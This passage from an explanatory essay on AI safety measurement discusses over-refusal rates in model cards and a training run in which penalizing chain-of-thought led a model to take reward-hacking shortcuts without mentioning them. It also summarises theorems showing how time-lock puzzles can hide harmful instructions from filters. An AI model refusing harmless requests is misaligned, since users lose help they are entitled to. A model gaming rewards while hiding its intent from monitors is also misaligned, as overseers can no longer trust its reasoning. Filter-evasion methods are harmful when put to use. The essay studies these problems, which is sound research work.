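Safety training also teaches models to refuse without any outside classifier. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the *over-refusal rate* as the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts a model refuses, and the *correct refusal rate* as the share of harmful prompts it refuses. Making a model more cautious can raise both. In one example, a model correctly explained how to blow up a balloon, but refused after researchers adjusted its internal activations to control its refusals. Their own method checks the model's first reply and changes it only on strong evidence that it was wrong.

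Over-refusal rates in system cards are often too small to compare. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists 0.08% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4, with margins of error of 0.09 and 0.07 percentage points. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* cites later figures of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The two rates for Opus 4.1 differ, perhaps because the later one covers only standard mode, for which the original card also gave 0.13%. Opus 4.5's over-refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, as one would expect if errors cluster near the boundary of what is prohibited.

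The 2026 cards show no single trend. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The tests also change. One Anthropic card includes a separate, harder set of harmless requests, and refusal rates on that set would not be comparable to rates on the standard one.

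Apart from the comparison of Fable and Mythos, these figures have no control group. Successive models differ in size, data and training, so we can't attribute a change in refusals to a particular constraint. The company that sells the model also writes the test, decides which prompts count as harmless, and chooses what to publish.

Rates measured on live traffic can also be misleading because refusals can change who uses the product. In the toxicology example, if half of the people asking about toxic chemicals stopped using the product, the overall false alarm rate would fall from 0.1% to about 0.05% even though the classifier had not improved.

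### Penalizing a sign of bad behavior

A classifier usually detects signs of harm, such as suspicious words, and training against such a sign can make it a less reliable indicator of the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that prints the answers a test expects.

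In a small training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run did not contribute to any released model.

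If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Judged by the 61% drop in wording, the training would have looked successful even as shortcuts became more common and harder to detect. Silent shortcuts are an example of the nearest unblocked strategy because they can earn the same reward as open ones without the penalty.

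In 2025, OpenAI deliberately tested rewarding a model for reasoning that passed a monitor. *CoT Monitoring* found that this could improve the model's behavior when optimization was light, but with enough of it, as *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains, models learn to hide their intent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally trained models in a similar way and warns that these accidents make it harder to tell how well aligned the company's current models are.

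### What an outside filter cannot guarantee

A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but any filter outside the model has limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no efficient filter can catch all harmful prompts while letting harmless ones through. The second condition is essential because a filter that rejects every prompt would catch all the harmful ones.

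Their main theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't tell that the prompt contains one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that there are many different harmless prompts, and that the filter runs without access to the model's weights.

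Two more theorems cover slower filters, which may run for any polynomial amount of time. These theorems rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with malicious users, for example by sharing a secret key with them. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the model's output. For any model, they construct a similar one and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the new model's harmful outputs from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

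Ball and colleagues' result on output filters matters only where harm is hard to recognize. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. A nerve agent recipe in plain language is much easier to identify. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

They also acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that in cryptography, weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The result is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee. But the theorems show only that some harmful requests can get through for some models, and a filter that stops most of the harmful requests people actually send can still prevent a lot of harm.

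Some deployed systems also fall outside the theorems' assumptions. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activations, which the filters in the theorems can't do. The proofs therefore don't rule out a perfect probe, but they give no reason to think one exists.
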